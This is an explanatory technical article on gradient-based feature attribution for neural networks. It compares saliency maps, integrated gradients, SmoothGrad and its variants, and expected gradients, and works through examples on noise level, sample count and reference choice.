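# SmoothGrad, expected gradients and correlated input features

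## Gradient explanations and why they are noisy

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number for how much it mattered. For neural networks, these numbers are usually computed from the gradient, which the software that trains the network can already calculate. Raw gradients tend to look noisy, and two widely used methods, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, reduce the noise by averaging many of them. This averaging introduces the assumption that the parts of the input are independent of one another, either in the random sampling or in the usual interpretation of the result, but pixels, words and audio samples are strongly related.

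The model is a function f that takes an input x, a list of d numbers x₁, …, x_d, and returns one number, the score f(x). An image classifier computes a score for every class, and an explanation concerns one of these scores, such as the one for "gazelle". Each number in x is a feature. In a colour photograph, a feature is the red, green or blue value of one pixel, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. An attribution is a list of d numbers, one per feature.

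The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Each one is the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes by a tiny amount and all the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole list. A saliency map displays these values in the shape of the image, coloured by size. For each pixel, it shows the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. Simonyan and colleagues introduced the version for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a linear function with the gradient as its weights approximates f close to the explained input, so the gradient plays the role of the coefficients in a linear model.

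### Sensitivity and contribution

Even in a linear model, we can use a weight to answer two different questions. For example, the model f(x) = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3x₃ gives the input x = (1, 10, 0) a score of 7.

| Feature | Weight (sensitivity) | Value | Weight × value (contribution) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| x₃ | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The score is most sensitive to x₃, which contributes nothing to its value of 7. The largest contribution comes from x₂, which has the smallest weight. A saliency map shows the weight column. Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the input, gives the last column.

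*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls the first kind of attribution local and the second global. Its example is a forecast of total capital from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives show where one more euro would add the most to the total, but how much of the final capital each investment supplied also depends on the amounts invested. Papers use the word "saliency" for both kinds. For language models, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses it only for the contribution of a word, whereas a saliency map in the 2013 sense shows sensitivity.

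*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) also points out a problem with using gradient × input to measure contribution: if black is coded as 0, the method can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Multiplying by the input's value amounts to comparing the input with an all-zero one, and zero may be a poor way to represent the absence of a feature.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

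In a nonlinear model, a feature can also have a large overall effect on the output but a small or zero gradient at the input being explained. This is called saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, the most common activation function in image networks, returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. The function f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

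Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects gradients on the way up. Choose a reference x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Move in a straight line from x′ to x, average the gradient along the way, and multiply by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the example, with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, which is the full change in the score. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

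The attribution equaled the change in the score because integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′). This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus and holds for ReLU networks despite their kinks. Gradient × input lacks completeness. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), it gives each feature 1, a total of 2, though the score is 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) give each feature ½.

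The drawback is that the attribution depends on the choice of reference. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the same product at the same point and move the reference to (1, 0). The attribution becomes (0, 1), because only x₂ now differs between reference and input. Both attributions are correct, each for its own reference. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) cites work in which black, white, blurred and random-noise references highlighted entirely different regions of one image.

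The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 result on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, also gives attributions that add up. Suppose the features are switched from absent to present one at a time. The Shapley value of feature i is the change in the prediction when it is switched on, averaged over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its method, SHAP, on this value and takes the prediction with some features absent to be the model's expected output given the features present. That expectation is hard to compute, and one of the paper's shortcuts is to assume that the features are independent. For a linear model, the shortcut gives wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the weight times the difference between the feature's value and its average. If x₃ in the table above averages 2, its value of 0 gets an attribution of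 −3 × (0 − 2) = +6, whereas weight times value gave 0. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with reference (0, 0), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

### Where the noise comes from

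A raw saliency map for a photograph often looks like television static with a denser patch somewhere near the object. The same network and image give the same map every time, so "noise" describes how the map looks to a person rather than any randomness in it.

Smilkov and colleagues traced the noise in gradient maps to how the gradient changes between neighbouring inputs. They added a single random perturbation to an image, with a standard deviation of 0.01, too small for a person to see. Then they moved in small steps from the original to the perturbed copy and recorded the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of one pixel. The network classified every image along the path correctly, but the three derivatives varied widely, even relative to the largest entry in the whole gradient. Maps of the original and the perturbed copy could therefore rank that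 pixel quite differently.

Differentiation multiplies the amplitude of each ripple in a function by its frequency, so ripples too small to matter for the score can dominate the gradient. For example, the graph of f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its derivative, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) states as theorems that the gradient operator amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over random perturbations suppresses them.

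Deep networks have many such ripples. A ReLU network is linear in patches, and its gradient jumps wherever the input crosses from one patch to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated the size of this effect in networks before training. Under their assumptions, a typical input activates half the ReLUs in each layer, and two inputs both activate only a quarter of them. The correlation between the gradients at the two inputs (a measure defined below) then halves with every layer, and after 24 layers it is about one part in 17 million. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, slow the decline to roughly 1/√L for L layers when combined with the usual rescaling of layer outputs. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect, so these figures describe untrained networks rather than the trained ones people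 explain. Other parts of the architecture add noise too. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* reports that work on an earlier method, FORGrad, attributes the noise mainly to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window, and striding, which skips positions.

None of this settles whether the noise is an artefact. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really be central to how the network decides, and they only conjectured that the fluctuations are meaningless. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) tested whether the noisy maps faithfully reflect what the network uses. They overwrote a 10 by 10 patch in the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with random values, then trained a network on the altered images. The patch could not help with classification,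 and test accuracy hardly changed, yet the saliency maps were nonzero there. Kim and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can be untruthful.

That conclusion seems too quick. A nonzero derivative on the patch means that the score changes when the patch changes, so the map describes the network accurately, even though it misleads anyone who reads it as a guide to the task. Their own explanation fits this better than their main claim does. They think irrelevant features show up because the network fails to filter them out during the forward pass.

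Later work attributes more of the noise to the model, since changing the model reduced it even when the explanation method stayed the same. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLUs bend. They then measured the average spatial frequency of the resulting maps, where a higher figure means a grainier map. On photographs from Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the raw gradient scored 0.390 for the standard network and 0.202 for the smoothed one, in the paper's scaled units. Integrated gradients left the standard network's figure almost unchanged at 0.396. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, but Mehrpanah and colleagues count the drop as a loss of faithfulness, because the averaged gradient belongs to a smoother function than the one the network computes. *Training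 for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) confirms earlier reports that training networks on deliberately misleading inputs also makes their maps sparser.

At least part of the noise is therefore real, because the function's gradient does change sharply between nearby inputs. The gradient at a single input can still be a poor guide to the decision. In the 2017 experiment, the derivatives fluctuated while the classification stayed the same. Averaging gradients over a neighbourhood of the input describes how the score responds across that neighbourhood, which is often what people want to know, but the result depends a good deal on which neighbours are included.

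### Correlated features

Two neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually lie on the same surface under the same light. Call their brightness values A and B, with averages μ_A and μ_B over many images. Their covariance is the average of the product of their deviations:

cov(A, B) = E[(A − μ_A)(B − μ_B)]

It is positive when the two tend to be bright together and dark together. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1 and does not depend on the units. The covariance matrix Σ holds the covariance of every pair of features, with each feature's own variance on the diagonal. Suppose both pixels have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels and a correlation of 0.95. Then Σ is

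| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,500 | 2,375 |
| B | 2,375 | 2,500 |

The off-diagonal entries limit which pairs of values occur. The difference A − B has a standard deviation of about 16 grey levels. It would be about 71 if the pixels were uncorrelated but their variances were unchanged. Such data form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal when each two-pixel image is plotted as a point. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) introduces the subject with this picture.

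Real photographs behave this way. In *Capturing Visual Image Properties with Probabilistic Models*, Simoncelli (2008) compared pixels 1, 3 and 8 positions apart in pictures of New York streets and found that their values were highly correlated, though less so as the distance grew. The correlation falls slowly enough that the vertical axis of his plot, which covers separations of up to about 300 pixels, starts at 0.85. For the 150,528 features above, Σ has more than 22 billion entries, so image models commonly assume that the covariance of two pixels depends only on their displacement, not on their position in the picture.

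Correlation between input features is a property of the data, and the gradient at a single input involves only the model. Correlation therefore enters an averaged explanation through the choice of inputs to average over. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the input being explained, each with different random noise added. Erion and colleagues proposed expected gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). This method averages integrated gradients over many references drawn from a data set, so the user doesn't have to choose a single reference.

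## Computing a SmoothGrad map: noise level, number of samples and form of the average

SmoothGrad uses the same gradient as a raw saliency map and computes it many times. The user picks an input x, a class score f, a noise level σ and a number of samples n, and then:

1. draws n arrays of random numbers, ε₁ to εₙ, each the same shape as x, taking every entry independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ;
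2. adds each array to x, which gives n noisy copies of the input;
3. computes the gradient of f at each copy, always for the same class, even if the network would classify some copies differently;
4. averages the n gradients, feature by feature.

Writing ∇f for the gradient, the result is

SG(x) = (1/n) × [∇f(x + ε₁) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)]

This takes n backward passes instead of one. The same averaging works with other attribution methods, but it multiplies the number of gradients they need by n. For example, integrated gradients with 50 points on the line needs 2,500 gradients when averaged over 50 noisy copies.

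Smilkov and colleagues found that the choice of how to display the averaged gradients matters a good deal. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so the sign of the gradient is informative. For ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer pictures. One possible reason is that a white ball on a dark background gives positive gradients and a dark ball on a bright background gives negative ones, even though both belong to the same class. Smilkov and colleagues also capped the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

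### The blurred model

Let f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)] be the model's average score over all possible noisy copies of x. Its graph is a blurred version of the graph of f, since each value mixes in the values around it. Moving x moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the derivative of the average equals the average of the derivatives:

∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

Step 4 estimates the right-hand side. A SmoothGrad map therefore estimates the ordinary gradient of f_σ rather than of f. It still measures sensitivity, and unlike the entries of an integrated gradients map, its entries do not add up to a difference between two scores.

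*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves the identity for bounded models whose output cannot change arbitrarily fast. The identity holds despite the kinks in a ReLU network, but it fails for functions with jumps. For example, a function that is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x has zero gradient on both sides of the jump, so SmoothGrad returns zero everywhere, even though the blurred function rises steeply through x = 0. A decision tree's output changes only at such jumps, so SmoothGrad cannot explain it.

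The proof uses a second formula, E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ², which gives the same answer using only the network's scores. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) use it in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* to connect SmoothGrad with LIME, a method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs at perturbed copies of the input. Their variant, C-LIME, draws the copies from SmoothGrad's normal distribution and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. With unlimited samples, the fitted coefficient of feature i is that feature's covariance with the score divided by σ², which equals the SmoothGrad value.

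So SmoothGrad gives the slopes of the best linear approximation to f across the cloud of noisy copies, and σ sets the size of the region it has to fit. The equivalence does not cover LIME as most people run it, which weights samples by distance, favours explanations with few features and sorts feature values into bins. Agarwal and colleagues also state the theorem for any function, but it holds only under the same condition as the blurring identity. At the jump in the example above, with σ = 0.1, the best-fitting line has a slope of about 4, but the average gradient is 0.

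### Blurring and sampling error

A real map differs from the raw gradient because of blurring, which σ controls, and differs from the exact gradient of f_σ because of sampling error, which depends on n as well. A function of one variable separates the two effects. Let

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(200x)

This is the rippled straight line from the previous section, with a slower ripple. Its gradient, 1 + 2 cos(200x), swings between −1 and 3. At x = 0 the raw gradient is 3, although the underlying line has a slope of 1.

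Averaging a cosine over normally distributed shifts keeps its frequency and multiplies its amplitude by exp(−200²σ²/2). For σ = 0.02 this factor is exp(−8), so the ripple shrinks from 2 to about 0.0007. The blurred model is practically the straight line, and an exact SmoothGrad value would be 1.

Fifty samples do not come close to that precision. Noise with σ = 0.02 typically shifts 200x by 4 radians, well over half a cycle, so the samples land throughout the ripple's cycle and their gradients have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The average of n independent gradients has a standard deviation of 1.41/√n. For n = 50 this is 0.2, about 300 times the size of the ripple that remains after blurring. Reducing it to the size of that ripple would take about 4.4 million samples.

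| σ | Ripple left by blurring at x = 0 | Sampling error, n = 50 | Sampling error, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 0.005 | 1.21 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.20 | 0.020 |

With σ = 0.002, taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of the value 2.85 but does not remove the ripple. Raising σ removes the ripple but spreads the sampled gradients further apart, so the average needs more samples. A SmoothGrad map can therefore be grainy because σ is too small or because there are too few samples. Two runs with different random seeds can distinguish these causes, since only the grain from sampling changes between runs.

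The example also helps with a dispute over whether SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. In *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) expand the average as a Taylor series. They get the raw gradient plus a term in σ² with third derivatives of f, a term in σ⁴ with fifth derivatives, and so on. They find no separate smoothing term in this sum and conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient.

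But the smoothing is the sum of the whole series. In the ripple example with σ = 0.02, the series multiplies the ripple by 1 − 8 + 32 − 85.3 + …, which sums to exp(−8). Stopping after three terms would make the ripple 25 times larger, so the individual terms don't indicate the size of the result. The expansion works even less well for a ReLU network's unsquashed class score, which is linear in patches. All its higher derivatives are zero at a typical input, so the series would predict that noise has no effect on the map. Seo and colleagues defend the expansion by citing results that neural networks can approximate any smooth function, but a network that stays close to a smooth function can have different derivatives.

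### How many samples a given precision takes

The 1/√n rule also holds for real networks. For each feature, the standard deviation of the n sampled gradients estimates the constant, and dividing it by √n estimates the sampling error of their average. This requires no extra backward passes.

Guarantees in advance are harder to come by. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, apply Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. If a gradient entry always lies in an interval of width R, then

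n = R² × ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

samples keep its error below t with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The ripple has R = 4, so an error below 0.2 with 95% probability takes 738 samples. The usual normal approximation puts the requirement at about 190. The guarantee costs more because it uses only the width of the interval. For a deep network even R is a problem, because the known bounds on the gradient grow with the product of the layers' weight sizes.

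Agarwal and colleagues give a bound for the whole map. The number of samples, n, grows with the square of the ratio of the largest gradient to the tolerated error, and with ln(d/δ), where d is the number of features. With δ = 0.05, going from 10 features to 150,528 multiplies the logarithm by less than three, but the largest gradient may well grow with the number of features too. The bound also contains an unspecified constant, so it shows how n scales but doesn't give a value to use. In their experiments, SmoothGrad needed far fewer samples than the theory predicts and converged faster than C-LIME.

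Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, try to avoid the sampling with a method called SmoothDiff. It breaks the average gradient into averages for the network's separate parts and treats only the nonlinear operations that make gradients erratic. They report a speedup of more than 100 times. That could greatly reduce the sampling error, but the user still has to choose σ.

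### Choosing σ and n in practice

Most users follow the advice Smilkov and colleagues gave in 2017. They expressed the noise's standard deviation, σ, as a share of the input's range (maximum minus minimum) and found that 10% to 20% balanced sharpness against the structure of the image. For pixel values from 0 to 255, that is a σ of 26 to 51. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples.

They made both judgements by eye, on photographs and with one ImageNet network, Inception v3. They illustrate the effect of the noise level with five pictures of gazelles and state that the best level depends on the input. The method helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. The figure of 50 samples is the point at which a viewer stops noticing improvement. Doubling n from 50 to 100 still cuts the sampling error by 29%, which could matter to someone who ranks features or compares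 two maps numerically.

Software defaults can be far from this advice. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, averages 5 samples with σ = 1.0 unless the user changes the settings. Five samples give about three times the sampling error of 50. σ is in the units of the input array, so its effect depends on how the user has scaled the image. With the usual ImageNet scaling, pixel values run from about −2.12 to 2.64, and σ = 1.0 is 21% of the range. If the values run from 0 to 1, it is 100% of the range and the noise hides the picture. A reported σ is therefore hard to interpret without the range. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, gives its settings as 20 samples and σ = 0.1.

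More noise makes the maps more stable. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for two inputs a distance D apart, the exact SmoothGrad maps differ by at most a constant times D × G/σ, where G is the largest size the gradient can have, so doubling σ halves the limit. Their constant of ½ is slightly too small, because for f(x) = |x|, where G is 1, the SmoothGrad value near x = 0 changes at a rate of about 0.8/σ. A constant of 1 is safe. The limit applies to the exact average, so maps computed from a finite number of samples also have sampling error. Stability alone is a weak reason to choose a large σ, because enough noise would make the maps of all inputs look alike.

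### Noisy values outside the valid range

Adding noise to a nearly white pixel often pushes its value above the maximum for an image. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted such values for 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 50 samples each and 20% noise. Every photograph produced some, and they made up 12.62% of all sampled pixel values. Zhou and colleagues call this share inherent noise and argue that it explains why SmoothGrad maps stay grainy even with many samples, since the average still includes gradients at impossible inputs.

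Their alternative, AdaptGrad, gives each feature its own noise level, according to how close its value xᵢ is to the nearer end of the range:

σᵢ = min(xᵢ − x_min, x_max − xᵢ) / (√2 × erf⁻¹((1 + c)/2))

Here erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, which describes probabilities under a normal distribution. The confidence level is c, and at the recommended c = 0.95, the denominator is about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 gets σᵢ = 0.22, a bright 0.9 gets 0.045, and pure black or white gets no noise. If pixel values were spread evenly, the expected share of invalid values would fall from 16% to 1.4%.

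AdaptGrad still averages signed gradients, so each map is the gradient of a blurred model. But the blur depends on the input, so the maps of two photographs are gradients of two different blurred models. Differences between the maps therefore reflect differences in both the photographs and the blurring.

The evidence for AdaptGrad concerns how the maps look. On a measure of sparseness, where a higher score means that fewer pixels dominate, the raw gradient of the VGG16 network scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561. SmoothGrad therefore scores worse than no smoothing, which suggests that sparseness captures something other than what people like about SmoothGrad maps. Sparseness also does not test whether the highlighted pixels matter to the network. The 12.62% counts sampled values and not their effect on the average, so it does not show how much of the visible grain comes from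 invalid values. Zhou and colleagues concede that AdaptGrad may retain more of the original gradient noise, because it limits σᵢ by the nearer end of the range even when there is more room on the other side. Staying within the range also does not make a noisy copy realistic, because the noise is independent for each pixel, while neighbouring pixels in real images vary together.

### Signed, absolute and squared averages, and VarGrad

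People use the name SmoothGrad for several calculations. The 2017 formula averages signed gradients, and any absolute value comes afterwards, for display. Some descriptions take the absolute value of each gradient before averaging. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares, and VarGrad computes the variance of the sampled gradients. In the ripple example, with σ = 0.02 and unlimited samples, the four give:

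| Form | What it computes | Result | Gradient of the blurred model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed SmoothGrad | average gradient | 1.00 | Yes |
| Absolute SmoothGrad | average size of the gradient | 1.44 | No |
| Squared SmoothGrad | average squared gradient | 3.00 | No |
| VarGrad | variance of the gradient | 2.00 | No |

Only the signed average lets positive and negative fluctuations cancel. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average of absolute values is not the absolute value of the average, so the blurring identity fails for the absolute form. If half the sampled gradients are +3 and half are −3, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 3. Taking the absolute value after averaging is harmless, because the map still shows the size of the blurred model's gradient and loses only its direction.

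The squared average equals the square of the signed average plus the variance, here 1 + 2 = 3. It therefore combines a feature's overall effect with the instability of its gradient, while VarGrad measures only the instability. Seo and colleagues describe VarGrad as independent of the gradient, which holds in the sense that adding a linear function such as 5x to the model raises every sampled gradient by 5 and leaves their variance unchanged. For the model f(x) = 5x, VarGrad is zero, although x is the only feature the model uses. A dark pixel in a VarGrad map may therefore belong to a feature with a strong effect and a constant gradient. VarGrad is more useful next to a signed map, because the square root of VarGrad/n is the sampling error of that map.

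Captum offers the signed, squared and variance forms, and applies them to the chosen attribution method's output. If that output is already in absolute values, the setting for the signed average produces an average of absolute values.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* argues for squaring gradients before averaging them, because signed gradients can cancel and hide a feature that matters. Its main test deletes pixels in order of attribution and tracks the network's score, so a lower result means that influential pixels were ranked earlier. On ImageNet, signed SmoothGrad scored 0.179 and squared SmoothGrad 0.157. However, the test ranked the signed maps by their negated values rather than by their magnitude, so a pixel with a large gradient of the wrong sign came last in the signed ranking and near the top in the squared one. The gain may therefore come from ignoring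 the sign. A user could also do that after averaging, and the average would still be the gradient of a blurred model.

### The noise level as a filter

The same work explains why maps of one image can disagree when only σ changes. It treats the score, as a function of a pixel's value, as a sum of waves. A wave's frequency k is how rapidly it rises and falls as the pixel gets brighter, and does not refer to fine or coarse patterns across the image. Taking the gradient multiplies each wave's amplitude by k, and averaging over the noise multiplies it by exp(−σ²k²/2). The product of these two factors is small for slow waves and for very fast ones, and peaks at k = 1/σ. A SmoothGrad map therefore emphasises frequencies around 1/σ, and raising σ shifts the emphasis towards slower waves.

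As a result, smoothing can reverse the ranking of two features. For f(x₁, x₂) = 0.01 sin(200x₁) + 0.5 sin(2x₂) at the point (0, 0), the raw gradient is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. With σ = 0.01, the exact SmoothGrad values are 0.27 and 1.00. Both rankings are valid, because f responds more to x₁ for very small changes and more to x₂ for larger ones.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* proposes a standard noise scale so that the user doesn't have to choose σ. The user computes squared SmoothGrad maps at several noise levels, sums the entries of each map, multiplies each sum by σ to the power 5/2, and keeps the level with the highest result. In theory, the filter's band best matches the frequencies in the model at this level. For one photograph, the rule gave σ = 0.5, far above the usual 10% to 20%, although the noise in that case was blended with the image rather than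 added to it.

The derivation wrongly assumes that noise filters squared gradients in the same way as signed ones. In the ripple example, the squared average settles at 3 as σ grows, so the product keeps growing and the rule selects the largest σ available. The paper also assumes that the network responds linearly to the distribution of noise, which it calls a strong assumption that is reasonable only for small perturbations. On ImageNet, the standard scale gave a deletion score of 0.187, worse than the 0.157 from plain 10% noise, though the paper reports an improvement on Food101, a collection of food photographs. The rule does make the choice of σ reproducible, which helps somewhat when comparing maps.

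A second proposal, SpectralLens, averages squared maps over many noise levels, drawn evenly between 0 and 1. Its deletion score on ImageNet was 0.169. The averaging keeps any single frequency band from dominating, but the even spread of noise levels is itself a choice, made for simplicity. A companion map, ArgLens, shows the noise level at which each pixel's squared attribution peaks. ArgLens seems more informative because it displays the dependence on σ instead of averaging it away. Both maps require gradients at many noise levels, so they take a lot of computation.

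### The cost in faithfulness

Since a signed map explains f_σ, it can be unfaithful to f. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure this with an explanation gap, the squared distance between the gradients of the original and smoothed models, summed over the data. A raw gradient has a gap of zero. In the ripple example with σ = 0.02, the average squared distance is 2, which is large compared with a typical slope of 1, even though the outputs of the two models never differ by more than about 0.01.

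Whether this counts as unfaithfulness depends on the question. To learn how the network reacts to a minute change, for example to find an attack that flips its answer, one needs the gradient of f, including its ripple. The gradient of f_σ better shows which parts of a photograph move the score when they change noticeably, provided that σ matches the size of that change. The explanation gap is based on the network's response to minute changes, so any smoothing is a loss by that measure.

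The smoothed model is usually not available as a separate network, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from the change in a map's average spatial frequency, the measure of graininess they also used on Imagenette. For networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, the estimated gap varied widely. SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but only from 0.222 to 0.221 with ViT-B16, a vision transformer. A change this small could mean that the transformer's gradient was already smooth at the scale of the noise, or that the measure misses what changed. Mehrpanah and colleagues list the measure's insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but it also means that if a map's emphasis moved from the dog to the lawn with its texture intact, the estimated gap would be zero.

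Training a smoother network avoids the gap. SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency only from 0.202 to 0.196 on the Imagenette network that Mehrpanah and colleagues trained with smoother ReLUs. Smilkov and colleagues found in 2017 that training on noisy images also produced cleaner maps, which SmoothGrad improved further. Both approaches change the model, so they don't help explain a network that is already in use.

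## Computing expected gradients: reference data and number of samples

Integrated gradients give an attribution of zero to any feature that has the same value in the input and the reference, however much the network relies on it. Gradient × input has a similar blind spot. With a black reference image, black pixels always get zero, so an explanation of the score for "killer whale" leaves out the black parts of the whale. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives this example and a medical one. If the reference patient has a blood sugar level of 0, a real patient with that level gets an attribution of zero for blood sugar, although the level would be fatal.

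Other single references also have problems. The valid image farthest from the input shares no pixel value with it but contains a lot of information about it, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy of the input results in low attributions for pixels that resemble their neighbours. A random-noise image matches the input at some pixels by chance. Averaging over many references reduces the effect of these matches, and expected gradients average over references taken from real data.

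### The formula and a worked example

The expected gradients attribution of feature i is

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Here x′ is a random member of a data set, and α is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over α alone would give integrated gradients for one reference, so the formula is the average of integrated gradients over all references. To estimate it, the computer repeats four steps:

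1. draw a reference x′ at random from the data set;
2. draw α, which picks a point on the straight line from x′ to x;
3. compute the gradient of the score at that point;
4. multiply each entry of the gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

The average of the results is the attribution. Each repetition takes one backward pass.

We can compute expected gradients by hand for f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, whose gradient is (x₂, x₁). Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the data set contains two references, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

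| Reference | Average gradient on the line | Difference x − x′ | Attribution | f(x) − f(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Average | | | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 |

The attributions add up to 1.5, which is the score of 2 minus the average reference score of 0.5. Expected gradients are therefore complete relative to the average prediction over the data set, rather than the prediction for a single reference.

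Averaging the references first gives a different answer. With the single reference (0.5, 0.5), the attributions are 1.125 and 0.625, which add up to 1.75 because the score at the average reference is 0.25 rather than 0.5. An early version of DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, used the average input as its single reference. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the SHAP values for a set of references are the average of the SHAP values for each reference.

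Expected gradients do not remove the blind spot completely. For a linear model, the attribution is wᵢ times the difference between xᵢ and the average reference value, so a pixel at exactly the average grey always gets zero, as a black pixel does with a black reference. This is an exception to Erion and colleagues' argument that the method avoids forcing any particular pixel value to be unimportant. In a nonlinear model, a pixel at the average grey can get a nonzero attribution, because the gradient along the line from a darker reference may differ from the gradient along the line from a brighter one.

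### How many samples to draw

A single repetition gives a very rough estimate. In the hand example, the estimated attribution of x₂ is 0 if the reference is (1, 1), and anything from 0 to 2 if it is (0, 0). The standard deviation of these estimates is 0.65, so the average of n repetitions has a sampling error of 0.65/√n. That is 0.29 for 5 repetitions and 0.05 for 200, compared with a true value of 0.5.

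For the same number of gradients, using a new reference for every gradient is usually better than computing accurate integrated gradients for a few references, because it averages over the references and the points on the lines at the same time. Four randomly drawn references with 50 points each also need 200 gradients, but the sampling error for x₂ is then 0.25, five times as large as with a new reference for every gradient. Almost all of this error comes from which four references were drawn.

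Erion and colleagues tested convergence on a synthetic data set with 1,000 samples and 60 features. They explained every sample with 1,000 references drawn from the full data set, repeated this with fewer references, and measured the average absolute difference between the two sets of attributions. The attributions had settled by 100 to 200 references, and they used 200 in their other benchmark experiments.

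That figure may be too low for photographs. The target in the synthetic data was a linear function of the features, and a model that learns it has nearly constant gradients, so only the choice of references adds much sampling error. An image network's gradient also varies along the line between each reference and the input, which adds more error. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 samples for its ImageNet maps and found that the sum of the attributions converged more slowly than with integrated gradients.

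Completeness provides a check on the estimate, since the attributions should sum to approximately f(x) minus the average prediction over the references. Computing that average takes only forward passes. A large gap means the estimate needs more samples, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it has enough, because errors in individual features can cancel. In the hand example, the wrong attributions (1.3, 0.2) also add up to 1.5.

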